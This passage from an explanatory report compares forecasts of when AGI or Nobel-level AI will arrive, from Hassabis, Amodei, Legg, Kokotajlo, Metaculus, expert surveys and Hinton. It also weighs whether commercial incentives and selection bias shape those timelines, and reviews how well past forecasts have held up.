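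This probably overstates the change. Hassabis's "five to ten years" in January may have included robots, while his even odds by the end of the decade did not, and the accounts of the October interview don't mention robots. It is therefore fairer to compare his January even odds with his October range. Assuming he now reaches even odds in the middle of that range, his date moved 20 months earlier if "the end of the decade" meant the end of 2030, but only eight months earlier if it meant the end of 2029.

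On the same reading, Hassabis's October forecast gives even odds over two and a half years, or a chance of about 24% a year. That is up from 13% or 16% a year in his January forecast, and falls within the 21% to 29% a year implied by Amodei's February hunch.

Hassabis's target is still harder than Amodei's, so if he gives AGI even odds by April 2029, he should give Nobel-level AI at least even odds by then, and perhaps by an earlier date. Amodei gave Nobel-level AI even odds by a date between February 2028 and February 2029. The two men might now give almost the same date for the same target.

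They still differed about how sure anyone can be. Amodei said in January that he found it very hard to see how AI could take longer than a few years, while Hassabis told the Stanford students that the future was "still to be written".

### Legg and "Minimal AGI"

Shane Legg, whose extrapolation Hassabis cited in April, still works at Google DeepMind. He expects an earlier date than Hassabis does, but for "Minimal AGI", an easier target. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

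Legg defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He uses "full AGI" for a system that can also match the best human minds, for example by developing new theories in physics, which he expects some years after Minimal AGI. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI.

At 24% a year, Hassabis's October forecast implies about a 28% chance of AGI, as he defines it, by the end of 2027. His "two to three years", taken literally, implies a lower chance. Legg's 65% for the same date doesn't contradict this, because it is for Minimal AGI, which requires only typical human ability, while Hassabis's AGI must match the best humans. If Minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Hassabis's range leaves only ten months to just under two years for AI to get from one level to the other.

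Legg has also changed his forecast less than almost anyone. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his average date for human-level AGI at 2028, and he still forecasts almost the same year.

### Forecasters outside the companies

Around the time of the Davos session, most outside forecasters expected AGI later than Amodei did, and many expected it later than Hassabis did, but they were answering quite different questions.

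Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a scored record. Its main AGI question is when a developer will publicly announce a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, score well on a broad exam, and solve programming problems on the first attempt. In early 2026, the forecasters' median was about 2033, and they gave roughly a one-in-four chance of an announcement by 2029.

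The models of late 2026 could almost certainly manage the exam and the programming. The car task requires a robot, so a system that could do any office job might still fail. A system could also pass without having any original ideas. The median is therefore not a forecast of Amodei's target or of Hassabis's, though the robot requirement makes it somewhat closer to the stricter AGI that Hassabis described at Davos.

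The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model, in which the full automation of coding came about three years later than in the old one. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it earlier, to mid-2028, according to the group's first-quarter update.

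The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The median researcher at OpenAI would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its agents, and Kokotajlo was roughly forecasting when that figure would reach 100% for engineers. This milestone is easier to reach than Nobel-level AI because it covers only one profession. Kokotajlo's timeline in January was therefore much longer than Amodei's, since Amodei expected AI to do everything about two years before Kokotajlo expected it to do all the coding.

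Experts give later dates in surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it gave them three descriptions of the world in 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cancer treatments by itself. The typical expert gave that scenario 23%, and gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. These aren't quite ordinary probabilities, because the institute asked the experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030.

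The fast scenario is close to Amodei's "country of geniuses", which Anthropic expected "almost certainly no later than 2030". This is probably the clearest disagreement between AI companies and outside experts in this period, because the targets are so similar. The panel's 23% would have had to more than triple to match Anthropic's view. However, the panel answered before the models of 2026 appeared. AI has since settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which makes the slow scenario look much less likely.

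The largest survey is older still. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Grace and colleagues asked the same question about every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no firm view and that their answers depended heavily on the wording.

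程 reports that Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that superintelligence might take another five to ten years. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. His range of 2031 to 2036 matches the one Hassabis gave at Davos, but it is for AI well beyond human ability. Human-level AI would have to come first, so Hinton doesn't clearly disagree with Hassabis's new date.

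| Forecaster | What has to happen | When they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | The fastest of three scenarios for 2030 | 2025 | 23% |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | Early 2026 | Median about 2033 |
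| Kokotajlo | AI is worth more to an AI company than all its software engineers | End of 2025 | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Hinton | Superintelligence | September 2026 | 5 to 10 years |
| Legg (Google DeepMind) | AI does what people can typically do | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |

Most of the outside forecasts predate METR's October finding of faster progress at Anthropic, so comparing them directly with what Hassabis said that month would be unfair. Kokotajlo changed his forecast by more than a year between December and April, which shows how quickly a careful outsider's forecast could change.

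### Do short timelines pay?

Both men gain a lot when people believe AGI is close. Investors pay more for shares in a company that might soon automate most office work, researchers want to work where they expect an important advance, and governments that expect AGI within three years are willing to talk to the people building it.

All three applied in 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Google was losing staff. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, had gone to OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Google's next flagship model was also months late. Telling staff in August that AGI was close was also a way of encouraging them to stay. Both men had plans for regulation that a short timeline made more urgent. According to InternetUA, Google DeepMind set up an institute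 that took up Hassabis's proposal for testing models before release.

Hassabis has partly conceded the point. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to prepare. At Stanford he suggested that some of the industry's messaging had "maybe some ulterior motives", such as raising money. He was talking about other people, but anyone in his position could be suspected of the same motives.

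Such an interest is a good reason to lean towards later dates than the two men give, though it is hard to say how much later. It is less helpful in explaining why Hassabis changed his forecast. He worked for Google throughout 2025, when short timelines would have been just as useful for raising money and hiring, yet for most of that year he said five to ten years. Kokotajlo's dates also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and he sells no AI. When he left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. If his and Hassabis's forecasts moved in the same direction over the same period, the evidence available to both is a simpler explanation than Google's staffing problems.

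People with the same interests also give different forecasts. 程 reports that in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that humanity had entered the AGI era, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he thought AGI had already arrived. If selling were all that mattered, Hassabis could have said the same, but he kept a definition that no existing system meets. He also told the Stanford audience that he would rather have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even though it might then have come ten years later. He loses nothing by saying this now, but it is an odd thing to say for someone trying to sell AI.

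Selection bias is subtler and harder to answer. People who think AGI is near are much more likely to start an AI company, or to work at one for 15 years, than people who think it is a century away. Amodei and Hassabis could both be sincere and still belong to a group that attracts people who expect AGI soon. People who join AI forecasting projects are also more likely to expect it soon, and organisations that warn about AI get more attention when the danger looks close. Metaculus's forecasters have less at stake, but many of them probably follow AI because they already think it is important.

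### How well have they done?

A forecaster's record offers some protection against these biases, but neither man's main forecast has come due. Amodei's original window of 2026 and 2027 is half over. Nothing like a country of geniuses exists yet, although AI has met one part of his 2024 description by proving unsolved theorems. On smaller questions, he has usually been right about the direction but has predicted dates that were too early. AI now writes nearly all the code at Anthropic, but not in most other places. The productivity gain he set as a test for the end of 2025 may have arrived about ten months late, if METR's central estimate is right. If Nobel-level AI were also ten months late, it would come between November 2027 and November 2028, which just reaches Hassabis's new range. One delay is weak evidence for that correction, but making it is a better guess than assuming no delay.

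Hassabis has made fewer forecasts than Amodei that can be checked this soon, and his ranges have shifted back and forth. His October 2026 range falls entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, before he switched to five to ten years. He now expects AGI sooner than he did at Davos.

Outside forecasters also often underestimated AI progress in 2026. The superforecasters did so for mathematics, Cotra for time horizons, and Greenblatt for the speed-up at the AI companies. *AI 2027* had predicted progress too early, and its team had to push its dates back before bringing them forward again. Amodei has changed his date less than any of the others except Legg, and it should be clear by January 2028 whether he was right to keep to it.
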